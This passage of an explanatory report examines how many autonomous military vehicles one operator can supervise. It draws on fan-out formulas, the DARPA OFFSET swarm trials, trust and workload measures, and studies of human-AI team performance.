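That can still be the correct policy. Call the loss from a dangerous manoeuvre L and the benefit of a sound but surprising one V. Allowing five surprising manoeuvres incurs L once, while stopping them all gives up V four times. Without time to examine each case, the operator should stop them all if L is greater than 4V. This holds when the danger is a mid-air collision and the benefit is a slightly more efficient patrol leg. But if the surprising manoeuvre is a wingman drawing fire away from a crewed fighter, V may be a pilot's life, and allowing the manoeuvres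 may be better.

Better agents strengthen the pilot's case. Suppose that in 1,000 manoeuvres an agent made one dangerous mistake and surprised the operator with 40 sound manoeuvres. Stopping every surprise would then make sense only if L exceeded 40V. Somebody would first have to establish those rates in conditions like those of the mission.

Judging each surprise on its merits would be better than either blanket policy, but it takes time. An operator may have several minutes to work out why a patrol aircraft has cut a corner. But two aircraft flying head-on, each at 400 knots, close a five-kilometre gap in about 12 seconds, so an operator who needs 20 seconds to understand a turn cannot judge it before the aircraft meet. Operators who have been out of the loop need the most time, and they are the ones who would have to make the judgement under the manual.

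The pilot's own experience illustrates this. On the first live flight of the autonomy software in one of these aircraft, the agent only had to hold an altitude and speed inside a marked area, but it made an inappropriate turn. To reduce the risk of a collision, the pilot commanded a heading that the team had planned beforehand, even though the task was simple and an expert was on call throughout. That was sensible in a flight test, where interrupting a good manoeuvre does almost no harm, but the pilot acknowledges that combat won't offer such controlled conditions.

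A useful manual would therefore add the available time to the pilot's list. For each task, it could give the shortest time in which a wrong action might cause harm and compare it with how long operators take in trials to understand a surprise. Operators should investigate before they intervene if they have enough time. Otherwise, the commander should choose the default before the mission, either letting the agent continue or ordering a holding action such as a safe heading. An agent that announces an unusual turn 30 seconds ahead would give operators time to investigate in some cases that would otherwise need a default.

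## How many machines one person can supervise

An operator who gets 30 seconds' warning of an unusual turn can act on it only if no other vehicle needs attention at the time. In 2012 few operators had to divide their attention between vehicles. The Defense Science Board found that most uncrewed systems needed at least two people per vehicle, one to operate it and another to watch the incoming data or protect the operator.

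Planners hoped to reverse the ratio so that one person could handle many uncrewed aircraft once the aircraft could fly themselves. The task force called it a fallacy to compare this operator to an air traffic controller, as some planners did, because each of the many aircraft a controller safely handles has its own pilot to deal with an engine failure. If an engine fails on an uncrewed aircraft, the operator has to become its pilot, switching from watching dots on a screen to flying a damaged machine whose condition may be unknown.

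A Pentagon programme had already shown one operator controlling four uncrewed combat aircraft, but only while everything went to plan. It had not explored serious failures or sudden changes in the situation, when having one operator instead of four pilots would matter. The task force therefore gave no fixed ratio, saying the right number depended on the vehicle's reliability, the mission, the interface and the consequences of failure.

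### Calculating fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can supervise before performance falls. The usual formula, originally meant for ground robots, has two quantities:

- NT, the neglect time, is how long the operator can leave a machine alone before its performance drops too far.
- IT, the interaction time, is how long the operator then needs to put it right.

While one machine runs by itself for NT seconds, the operator can attend to NT / IT others, one after another. Adding the machine that is running gives:

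fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If the operator can leave each vehicle alone for 120 seconds and then has to spend 30 seconds on it, fan-out is 120 / 30 + 1, or 5.

Five vehicles would take up all of the operator's time, because each one needs 30 seconds out of every 150. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Under that limit, the operator could supervise only three vehicles (0.7 × 5 = 3.5, rounded down).

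The formula also assumes that a vehicle in trouble gets help immediately. In practice it may have to wait because the operator is busy with another vehicle or has not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell added this waiting time, WT, to the interaction time:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With 60 seconds of waiting, the result is 120 / 90 + 1, or about 2.3, so the operator can supervise two vehicles instead of five.

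In a test of this idea, 12 people, most of them officers or trainee officers, each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking enemy air defences. Including the waiting times lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the planning software. Most of the waiting, 63 percent in easier sessions and 72 percent in harder ones, happened because people had not realised that an aircraft needed attention. One version of the software warned of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

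The revised formula gives a cautious limit rather than an exact prediction. A waiting vehicle does not take up the operator's time, so WT is really a penalty for the time vehicles spend in trouble. Waiting also grows with the number of vehicles, while the formula treats it as fixed. Queueing theory can estimate how quickly it grows. Suppose that NT and IT still average 120 and 30 seconds but vary at random, with many short intervals and a few long ones, and that the operator notices every problem at once:

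| Vehicles | Operator busy | Two or more vehicles need help at once | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% of the time | 8% of the time | 6 seconds |
| 3 | 55% | 21% | 14 seconds |
| 4 | 69% | 38% | 24 seconds |
| 5 | 80% | 55% | 37 seconds |

The simple formula allows one operator to supervise five vehicles, but at least two of them would need help at the same moment more than half of the time, even if the operator were perfectly attentive.

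Both formulas also assume identical vehicles, but the operator on the coast has three different kinds. *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 12 undergraduates worked with two kinds of software, one that assigned uncrewed vehicles and one that kept a vessel on its path. Monitoring two systems instead of one raised the students' workload from about 40 to 48 out of 100, although the total number of tasks was the same. It also lowered their situation awareness, more so when the two systems were of different kinds. The students rated their own workload and awareness, so this is modest evidence, but it suggests that four identical aircraft would be easier to supervise than the coastal operator's mixture.

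### Two failures in the same minute

Suppose an engine fails on one of the coastal aircraft just as the boat's position receiver fails and the boat turns towards the rocks. The aircraft can glide for 40 seconds, and the boat will reach the rocks in 50. Each problem needs 30 seconds of the operator's attention. Even an operator who notices both failures immediately and makes no mistakes can save only one machine, because fixing both takes 60 seconds, which is ten seconds too late for the boat if it comes second and 20 seconds too late for the aircraft if that does.

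These two failures happen at the same time, but together they need only one minute of the operator's time, or about 0.4 percent of a four-hour mission. Average workload doesn't reflect this overlap, so it would make the operator seem almost idle and able to take on more vehicles.

Failures also tend to share causes, such as fog, high wind or a jammed radio, that can affect every vehicle within seconds. Multiplying the vehicles' individual failure rates therefore greatly underestimates how often several fail together.

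A stop command for the boat would solve the problem here. If the operator can send it within five seconds, they have 35 seconds left for the aircraft, and the boat can wait several minutes in a weak current.

### Groups, exceptions and a second operator

The formulas describe an operator who attends to each vehicle in turn. Designers can avoid some of that work by letting the operator command a group. For example, an operator might order six small aircraft to search a cove, and software would divide the water among them and keep them apart. Giving the same order to sixty aircraft would take about the same effort. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) describe this aim as scale invariance in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. A display can also show the group as one shape or a heat map, but operators often still need to see individual robots to diagnose faults, so commanding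 groups saves more effort in giving orders than in dealing with failures.

In management by exception, the vehicles carry on unless the operator intervenes. In the most automated version of the experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, for example, the aircraft automatically armed and fired their weapons when the rules allowed it, and the operator had 30 seconds to veto each action. Waiting still reduced the predicted fan-out by 36 percent, because people were slow to notice when the plan itself needed changing. Software can alert the operator only to exceptions it detects.

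When several exceptions arrive together, software can also help decide which to handle first. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) trained a model on people's choices of which robot to control when they had only a few. The model then predicted which robot in a larger fleet they would choose if they could watch them all. In a study with 12 participants, this helped them with a simulated navigation task. But a model trained on easy situations may rank a rare emergency badly.

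The operator can also pass a vehicle to someone else. If a colleague takes the gliding aircraft, the operator has time to save the boat. But the colleague has to know where the aircraft is and what has failed, and a 30-second briefing would leave only ten seconds to act. A reserve operator who is already following the mission could take over faster. If five operators with four vehicles each shared one reserve, six people would be supervising 20 vehicles. That is about 3.3 vehicles per person, which is more accurate than four because it counts the reserve.

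### A swarm in a training town

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, tested the command of swarms, large groups of vehicles that coordinate much of their own movement, in a programme called OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET). Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an interview with the roboticist Julie Adams, gives the goal as up to 250 air and ground robots working across ten city blocks for three hours or more.

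The exercises took place at military training towns, where robots searched the buildings and streets for clues and a high-value target. Printed codes represented people, explosives and information. Some codes had radio beacons that could disable a robot until it reached a "medic".

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a swarm used by a team led by Raytheon BBN. The swarm had up to 55 aircraft and 30 ground vehicles at the third exercise, and up to 50 aircraft and 60 ground vehicles at the fourth. At the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, it had up to 139 aircraft and 44 ground vehicles, plus simulated vehicles. The real vehicles were all small, and most were cheap commercial models costing about $750 to $3,900.

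The commander wore a virtual reality headset and used two hand controllers to turn and enlarge a model of the town. The team chose this over a flat map because a map shows little of the sides of buildings or the space between them. An icon beside each vehicle could show its battery, radio link, equipment and current task. Spoken messages announced failures.

Before each mission the team wrote a plan in phases, and the commander started each phase by pressing a virtual button. To respond to something new, the commander chose a tactic, such as surveying a building. These tactics worked much like the plays in earlier research. Software then picked suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own route. An aircraft with a low battery could signal for a replacement and fly home. The commander could also pick vehicles by name, but this took more time and effort.

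### What the commander's workload showed

Software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, using data from body sensors, a microphone and a noise meter. About 3 percent of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) were above the threshold for overload. The longest continuous period of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. Adams and colleagues concluded that one person can supervise 100 robots of different types in a real environment.

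The 3 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the estimates of visual workload came from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft, even though watching the swarm was a large part of the job. Stress also appeared to raise the estimates of physical effort. The 3 percent figure also includes quiet periods. On 16 November, while the team tried to keep as many vehicles as possible moving for visiting officials, 16 percent of the estimates showed overload. That share fell to about 5 percent after most of the visitors had left.

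The same commander led four of the measured shifts in the town, which allows a rough comparison:

| Shift | Real vehicles available | Simulated vehicles | Estimates showing overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 16 November | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17 November, noon | up to 118 | up to 125 | 6.1% |
| 18 November, morning | 27 | none | 2.3% |

The swarm on 16 November had more than four times as many vehicles as the smallest of these swarms, and about three times the share of overload. That is encouraging for group command, since an operator who had to attend to each vehicle separately could not have managed 121. However, the visitors, weather and equipment faults also differed between shifts, so the table cannot isolate the effect of swarm size.

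The claim of 100 robots also needs qualification. During the 16 November shift, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, of which at most 91 were real. The total does not show how many were moving at the same time. The largest shift, with 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles, had two commanders.

Other people also did essential work. Safety spotters watched the vehicles in the field, and staff changed batteries and looked after the software that relayed orders. A team leader sometimes told the commander which tactics to use. Both commanders had helped develop the system and typically spent three to eight hours a week using its interface. On 17 November one of them repaired a faulty display during the mission, which an ordinary soldier could not have done.

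### What went wrong in the exercises

Many vehicles got in each other's way as they launched, partly because DARPA had deliberately limited the launch area and time to make teams deal with the logistics, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). The vehicles usually tried to free themselves. If they stayed stuck, the commander could nudge them, for example by sending an aircraft higher, or give them a new task. On the visitors' day the commander did this early to get the swarm moving, and workload jumped.

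Several failures combined during the noon shift on 17 November. Gusts reached 28 miles an hour, the strongest the team had flown in. The radio network failed repeatedly for the first hour and a half, and each time it was restarted, all the vehicles had to be restarted too. At 13:31 the commander launched the mission plan, and almost immediately some of the older aircraft began to fall, probably because the wind had tilted them beyond their limits. Colleagues were asking the commander to recall the rest, but the commander could not do so because the display was not receiving the vehicles' positions. The recall began at 13:37.

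Problems with the wind, the radio and the display came at the same time, and for six minutes the commander could do little for any of the aircraft. Problems spread out to one every few minutes would not have been difficult to handle. The older aircraft cost about $750 each, so the team could afford to lose a few. A commander whose vehicles carry weapons or escort crewed aircraft could not accept such losses, and would need a smaller fleet or much better automatic recovery.

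Delayed information caused trouble on other occasions. One commander recalled giving orders when the positions on the display were at least half a minute old, and said, "We were flying blind." The same commander felt most overloaded when the software could not be trusted to choose vehicles. In one early shift, it assigned real and simulated aircraft interchangeably while people were working near the real ones. The commander could no longer benefit from commanding groups and had to pick out the simulated aircraft one by one, knowing that a mistake could hurt someone.

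Adding a second commander had mixed results. The two divided the town into east and west and agreed to talk when they worked near the boundary. One felt a lower workload and trusted their partner to look after the other half, but the partner felt a higher workload because of the extra conversation and the need to work out who had caused each event near the boundary. The sensors recorded only the first commander's workload, which never reached overload. A fixed boundary seems to have made sharing the work easier, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single shift with half of the measurements missing.

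### When the number of vehicles changes

Swarms shrink as batteries run down and vehicles fail, and grow when replacements arrive. Hunt and colleagues studied how these changes affect the person watching. They showed 34 participants seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared during each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

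Adding or removing two drones between clips had little effect on accuracy. But for a swarm of a given size, people tended to report a higher workload if it had just shrunk to that size, and a lower workload if it had just grown to it, than if its size had not changed. When the swarm changed by eight drones, this workload pattern disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

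Hunt and colleagues concluded that effort stays high after a small decrease in the number of vehicles, while a large change gives the operator a mental reset. They suggested that designers add vehicles gradually and consider using large changes to produce this reset. Adding vehicles gradually is reasonable, since accuracy dropped after large increases, but deliberately startling an operator is much harder to justify. A simpler possible explanation for the apparent lingering effort is that people chose ratings close to their previous ones. The researchers acknowledged that software can do most of this kind of monitoring, and that operators spend more of their time assigning tasks and handling new problems.

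### Launching a swarm and keeping it going

The commander started the OFFSET mission plan by pressing a button, which hardly changed the commander's workload, according to Oregon State University. Workload rose when the commander prepared a new tactic and dropped once the vehicles had their orders. The number of vehicles one person can launch therefore depends mainly on the software, the launch area and the ground crew, while the number that person can supervise depends on how often vehicles need help and how many need it at once.

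Simulated vehicles can obscure this difference. The simulated vehicles in the OFFSET swarm never blocked one another and carried out orders automatically. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET swarm system, RISE, which could simulate more than 100 vehicles on one computer by leaving out the robots' navigation software and nearly all of their sensor data. A detailed simulation could handle only about ten. The simple version was very useful for developing tactics. The team changed its landing tactic so that aircraft landed near a recovery point, tested the change in simulation within two hours, and used it in the field the same day with more than 70 aircraft. But the simple simulation omitted many of the faults that would occupy an operator.

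Those faults become a bigger problem as the fleet grows. Suppose each vehicle has a 1 percent chance of needing urgent help in any minute, independently of the others. The chance that two or more need help in the same minute is about 0.06 percent with four vehicles and 26 percent with 100. Making the fleet 25 times larger therefore makes simultaneous emergencies about 450 times as likely. A shared cause such as wind would make them more likely still. An operator can supervise such a fleet only if the vehicles can make themselves safe or the mission can still succeed if some are lost.

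Earlier results have a similar limit. Operators managed a dozen simulated vehicles with the IMPACT control system, which is good evidence that plays reduce the work of giving orders, but provides less evidence about serious failures. The same question will arise if entrants in the Orchestrator challenge promise that one commander can control a whole fleet. A useful answer would give the number of vehicles together with the failures the operator had to handle, the time available and the losses. The operator on the coast might manage four vehicles in clear weather and open water, but only two in fog near the rocks.

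## Measuring trust, reliance and team performance

Whether a test shows that one operator can manage four vehicles depends partly on what the testers measure. After a search, the operator might report high trust and a moderate workload, and have accepted nearly all of the software's advice, but still have failed to find the boat. All of these results could be accurate, because they measure different things. A display that improves one can make another worse.

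### Trust questionnaires

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking people, but they have not agreed on what to ask. The 2021 review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* identified 30 scales and many single questions, according to *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025).

The most widely used trust questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, published in 2000. People rate 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", from 1 to 7. Its developers tested single words and later turned them into statements. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) criticised the developers for not reporting how they turned the words into statements.

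The 2025 paper gives the scale better support. In two experiments with 270 people each, participants read about AI systems, such as a self-driving car, that performed well or badly or treated their users fairly or unfairly. Average trust scores differed by at least 1.5 standard deviations between the good and bad versions. Statistical models that included the trust score explained more than 70 percent of the variation in people's intentions to use the systems. But the participants only read about these systems. Some of the agreement between trust scores and intentions was also almost inevitable, because "I am confident in the system" is close in meaning to "I would follow the system's recommendation".

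The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon, developed a nine-statement questionnaire called the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Four statements concern understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and five concern performance, such as "The system performs consistently". Scoring the two parts separately is useful because an operator may know that a system usually works without knowing when it will fail. However, the understanding score only measures whether operators think they understand the system. A tester can check whether they do by describing a situation and asking them to predict what the system will do.

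#### Whether TOAST predicts behaviour

*Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) compared TOAST scores with people's behavior. In the study, 294 online workers sorted pictures of bullets and empty casings with help from a program called Helper, which was right either 90 or 60 percent of the time. The workers first decided item by item whether to take over from Helper. Later they chose between Helper and manual sorting for four items at once, with penalties of 1 to 100 points for each mistake.

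In the first phase, trust scores fell among workers with the poor Helper and held steady among those with the good one, as they should. In the second phase, scores fell by similar amounts in both groups, although the good Helper was as accurate as before. Workers may have disliked the penalties or having to commit to four items at a time. A falling trust score therefore does not prove that the machine has become less trustworthy.

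The share of people who sorted by hand rose with the penalty, from 56 percent at the lowest penalty to about two-thirds at the highest. TOAST scores had almost no correlation (r = −0.03) with how strongly each person responded to the penalty. A few months earlier, Porter and Fealing had recommended the scale for anyone using any system, including to predict misuse and disuse.

The result does not support that recommendation, but it is weak evidence against it. People who trust Helper completely will use it at every penalty, and people who do not trust it at all will never use it, so neither group responds to the penalty. The correlation could therefore be near zero even if trust determined how much people used Helper overall. A better test would compare trust scores with each person's total use. Even so, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues acknowledge in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated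 Systems Survey’?* that trust may not perfectly predict reliance, although designers routinely treat trust as a target.

Another questionnaire, listed in HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024), is easier to compare with a machine's record because it asks people to estimate what percentage of the time a robot will be "dependable", "reliable" or "unresponsive". If the operator expects the boat to be reliable 95 percent of the time and its logs show 80 percent, the difference is a rough measure of overtrust. This comparison does not work for the items "friendly" and "pleasant". People can also understand the same word differently, and Webb and Hunt suggest defining the terms beforehand to reduce this problem.

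### The reliance table

Software can record every time an operator accepts or overrides a recommendation. These records show behaviour directly, but the overall acceptance rate is a poor measure of how well the operator and machine work together.

Suppose planning software on the coast makes 100 recommendations, each a choice between two vehicles, and 80 are right. Operators use it with two different displays:

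| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 80 | 76 | 74 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 20 | 12 | 6 |
| All recommendations accepted | 88 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations replaced by a right decision | 8 | 14 |
| Right decisions in total | 84 | 88 |

There are only two vehicles to choose from, so an operator who rejects a wrong recommendation always makes the right decision. With display B, operators therefore make four more right decisions, even though they accept eight fewer recommendations. A programme that judged displays by how much operators relied on the software would choose the worse display.

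The team's score is the machine's score, plus the number of machine errors the operator corrects, minus the number of correct recommendations the operator overrules. That gives 80 + 8 − 4 = 84 for display A and 80 + 14 − 6 = 88 for display B. Total acceptance doesn't distinguish corrections from mistaken overrides, so testers have to count them separately.

Display B's advantage depends on what operators do after rejecting a recommendation. With many vehicles to choose from, an operator may reject a wrong one and then pick another wrong one. If q is the proportion of rejected wrong recommendations that operators replace with right decisions, display A scores 76 + 8q and display B scores 74 + 14q, so B is better only if q is more than one-third.

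Which display is better also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Display B prevents six mistaken acceptances but adds two mistaken rejections. Display A is therefore better if a mistaken rejection does more than three times as much harm as a mistaken acceptance, as it could when the recommendation is to take cover from an incoming missile.

#### What the operator would have decided alone

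The table also omits what operators thought before they saw the recommendation. With display A, operators accepted 12 wrong recommendations. They might have made the same 12 mistakes alone, in which case more training in the task would help. They might instead have had the right answer all 12 times and changed it after seeing the recommendation, in which case they already know enough and need a reason to keep to their own judgement.

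Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, distinguish such cases by recording whether the person's first judgement, the machine's advice and the final decision were each right or wrong. This gives eight combinations. In four of them the person and the machine start on opposite sides:

| Person's first judgement | Machine's advice | Final decision | Campagner and colleagues' name |
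|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance |

The classification is useful, although "beneficial over-reliance" is an odd term for following good advice. To apply it, testers must record the operator's answer before showing the recommendation. This takes time and may make operators think harder or defend their first answer. Testers could limit the effect by doing this for only a sample of decisions and comparing the operator's behaviour on those decisions with the rest.

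### The operator's awareness and workload

A good decision can come from luck, and an operator who has lost track of events may still do well until something goes wrong. Testers therefore also measure situation awareness and workload. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies expert committee report with recommendations for the US Air Force, describes measures of both as extensively studied and validated for work with automation.

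#### Situation-awareness probes

The usual way to measure situation awareness in a simulator is to pause the mission without warning, blank the screens and question the operator. The method is called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. On the coast, the questions might be:

- Perception: Which vehicle has stopped?
- Understanding: Which vehicle can no longer finish its task on time?
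- Anticipation: Which cove will still be unsearched at 16:00?

The testers compare the answers with the simulator's data. Someone guessing among four vehicles would be right 25 percent of the time, so a score of 40 percent is only 15 points better than guessing.

Blanking the screens makes this partly a memory test. An operator who can find any vehicle's battery level in two seconds has little reason to memorise it, but gets a low score for not remembering it. Testers also cannot pause a real mission, so this method works only in simulation. They can instead leave the screens on and time the answers, though the questions add to the workload and may draw attention to a problem the operator had missed. Asking operators to rate their own awareness is easier, but someone who has not noticed that the boat has stopped has no reason to give a low rating.

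#### Workload ratings

The standard workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. A typical question is "How hurried or rushed was the pace of the task?" Researchers usually combine the six ratings into a score from 0 to 100, sometimes giving more weight to the scales that each person considers most important.

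The combined score can hide high ratings on individual scales. Six ratings of 50 give an unweighted average of 50, but so do ratings of 90 for mental demand and time pressure and 30 for everything else. An operator who gives the second set of ratings may be close to overload. A single rating at the end of a long mission can also hide how high the workload was in the busiest minute.

A lower workload is not always an improvement, because an operator who has stopped checking the vehicles will also find the job easy. Testers can measure operators' spare attention by adding a small second task, such as pressing a button when a light comes on, and timing the responses. This shows when the operator was busy, but the second task adds some work.

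#### Physiological signals

Sensors can monitor operators continuously, with no need to question them. Webb and Hunt cite research linking trust in an autonomous agent to where and how long people look, how wide their pupils are and how open their eyes are.

Physiological signals are hard to interpret. Pupils widen with mental effort, but also in dim light. An operator who keeps watching the boat may distrust it, or may be watching because it has found something interesting. These signals are therefore most useful for finding the moments that testers should examine in the logs. If an operator's pupils widen and the log shows that the boat was turning towards the rocks at that moment, the cause is fairly clear, but the pupil data alone would leave many possible causes.

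### Mission outcomes and teamwork

Commanders care most about outcomes, such as whether the team found the boat, how long it took and what it lost. But outcomes also depend on the weather, the target and luck. Suppose a new display raises the chance of finding a boat from 70 to 80 percent. Testers would need about 290 searches with each display, old and new, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level. Few programmes can afford that many live missions, so testers also have to look at individual decisions.

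The National Academies report also describes team performance as not decomposable, meaning that a result cannot be divided neatly among the team's members. If the software sends the ground vehicle to the right cove and the operator spots the boat under a net, neither would have succeeded alone, and adding up their separate scores would not show that each needed the other. Measures of how the team communicates can help. The same report cites a 2018 study by McNeese and colleagues in which a software teammate communicated less proactively than people did. Over time, its human teammates also became less proactive, and the team's coordination suffered. A test that recorded only the first few results could easily miss such a decline.

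A team's opinion of how well it works together is not a reliable measure of its performance. *Who/What is My Teammate?* (2021) compared human, mixed and all-AI teams in a simulated emergency and found that members' sense of how well they thought together did not predict their team's performance.

### Comparing the team with each member alone

Suppose an operator alone chooses the right vehicle 70 percent of the time, the software alone 80 percent, and the two together 75 percent. The team is five percentage points more accurate than the operator alone but five points less accurate than the software alone, so a trial needs both comparisons to give the full result.

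A commander can compare the team with the person alone to decide whether to give operators the software. Comparing the team with the machine alone shows how much human approval improves or worsens performance, which matters even where law or policy requires a person to decide. Researchers call it synergy when a team does better than either member alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments that measured all three. Teams did considerably better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but on average they did worse than whichever member was better alone:

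| Experiments | Team compared with its better member (g) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as text | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Results differ sharply between teams with a stronger person and teams with a stronger machine, which can't be seen from the overall average. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. In recognising birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 69 percent.

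The hotel team had enough right answers between its two members to score higher than it did. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 12 percent of the reviews (0.45 × 0.27), and someone who always knew which member to believe would have scored 88 percent. The same calculation gives 95 percent for birds. The people judging birds came much closer to their limit, probably because people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the machine is wrong.

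Campagner and colleagues reach a related conclusion from seven medical datasets. A team of a person and an algorithm can outperform both members only if each corrects enough of the other's errors. People tended to correct the algorithm less when it was much stronger than they were, which the paper calls the dominance trap. But the team could still outperform both members despite some automation bias if the person and the algorithm made different mistakes. On the coast, an operator who knows the tides may therefore contribute more than one who is slightly better at the calculations the software already does.

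#### How far to trust the average

In more than 95 percent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person made the final decision after receiving input from an algorithm. An operator approves a vehicle's plan in much the same way, so the negative result is relevant here. As military software improves, human approval could reduce average accuracy more often.

Average accuracy is not always the right goal. Suppose a machine makes five mistakes in 1,000 decisions, one of which would destroy a friendly aircraft. A human reviewer prevents that mistake but introduces 20 minor ones. Accuracy falls from 99.5 to 97.6 percent, yet most commanders would prefer the human-machine team. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise argue for keeping people involved where they can reduce rare but very serious errors.

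The experiments also varied enormously, and the researchers could explain only part of the variation. Comparing a team with the better of its two members can make the team look slightly worse than it is. If both members are really right 75 percent of the time, but each score has a random error of about three points, the higher score will average nearly 77. This bias is small when one member is clearly better.

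The analysis excludes tasks that a person or a machine cannot do alone. One operator cannot steer four vehicles by hand, so the person-alone score for the coastal search would be meaningless. A conventional crew with one operator per vehicle would be a fairer comparison, with the extra staff counted as a disadvantage.

#### What later research found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the results. The agents found 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. Again, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better member alone (g = −0.35).

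However, only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI's score alone, so the negative figure is based on less than a tenth of the evidence. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, such as when software plans a route and the operator judges whether the cove is still worth searching. This association does not prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. The human checks of the agents' work were also small, covering 30 papers at each stage.

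*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines all 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and argues that the original experiments gave people little chance to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice, and never told participants whether their decisions were right. When people received explanations from the AI but no feedback on their decisions, human–AI teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, teams tended to do better (g = 0.30), but this estimate comes from only 24 results and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

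None of the experiments tested feedback by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Feedback is still a plausible explanation, because people can't learn when to overrule a machine without finding out who was right. Military operators may not get that feedback on missions. If the software reports that a cove is empty and nobody looks again, the operator never learns whether the report was correct. Operators would have to get feedback from simulations with known answers instead.

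### From students to personnel under threat

Most of this evidence comes from students and online workers doing short tasks. Because these tasks differ from military work, the results can overstate or understate how well trained operators would perform.

Lack of practice probably makes human-AI teams look worse. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did. Incentives may also matter. People sorting bullets in the TOAST experiment could earn a bonus of up to one dollar, and 174 of the 294 earned none, so some had little reason to check Helper's work carefully.

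Short experiments can also make people look more alert than they would be on a long mission. If a machine fails once in 1,000 decisions, an experiment with 30 trials has about a 3 percent chance of including a failure. Researchers therefore use much less reliable machines, such as Helper, whose frequent errors give people a reason to keep checking.

Some findings seem to carry over to military personnel. *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* reports a survey of 142 operational fighter pilots about the system that pulls aircraft up before they hit the ground. It identified influences on trust consistent with earlier research. This supports using laboratory work to decide which influences to study, but a survey of attitudes cannot show that pilots would accept or override a system at the same rates as students.

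Results can also fail to carry over when the setting changes, even if the users are skilled. The National Academies cites an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The researchers found the causes only by studying the clinics. A test in a quiet office would similarly miss conditions on the coast, such as glare on the screen, radio traffic and an operator who has been awake for 20 hours.

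Realistic pressure can change a result, as the evacuation experiment with smoke and an alarm suggests, but no experiment can ethically reproduce the fear of being killed. Experiments with students are therefore best for ruling out poor displays and choosing which ones to test further. Differences between displays are more likely to carry over to military use than exact figures such as "operators reject 73 percent of wrong advice". Armed forces would need to estimate those figures with trained crews working long shifts in which failures are rare.

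### Measures that are still missing

In 2022 the National Academies identified four gaps in the measurement of human-AI teams:

- Researchers had produced many measures of trust, of people's understanding of AI systems and of the quality of explanations, but still had to establish which ones were reliable and valid.
- They lacked practical methods for detecting when an AI system biases people's decisions for the worse.
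- Measures of resilience, meaning how well a team adapts to conditions nobody anticipated, were at an early stage.
- For measurement during a mission, researchers did not know which signals to take from the AI system or how to interpret its interactions with people.

The committee wanted researchers to agree on common methods so that they could compare their results. Three years later, *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) still described a need for standard benchmarks.

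Testers can already measure bias in an operator's decisions by recording the operator's first judgement, then counting how often wrong advice changes a right answer. Resilience is harder to measure because crews can prepare for a surprise failure once it has been used in a test. Testers could keep a large collection of unfamiliar failures and measure how long each crew takes to notice the failure, make the vehicles safe and resume the mission.

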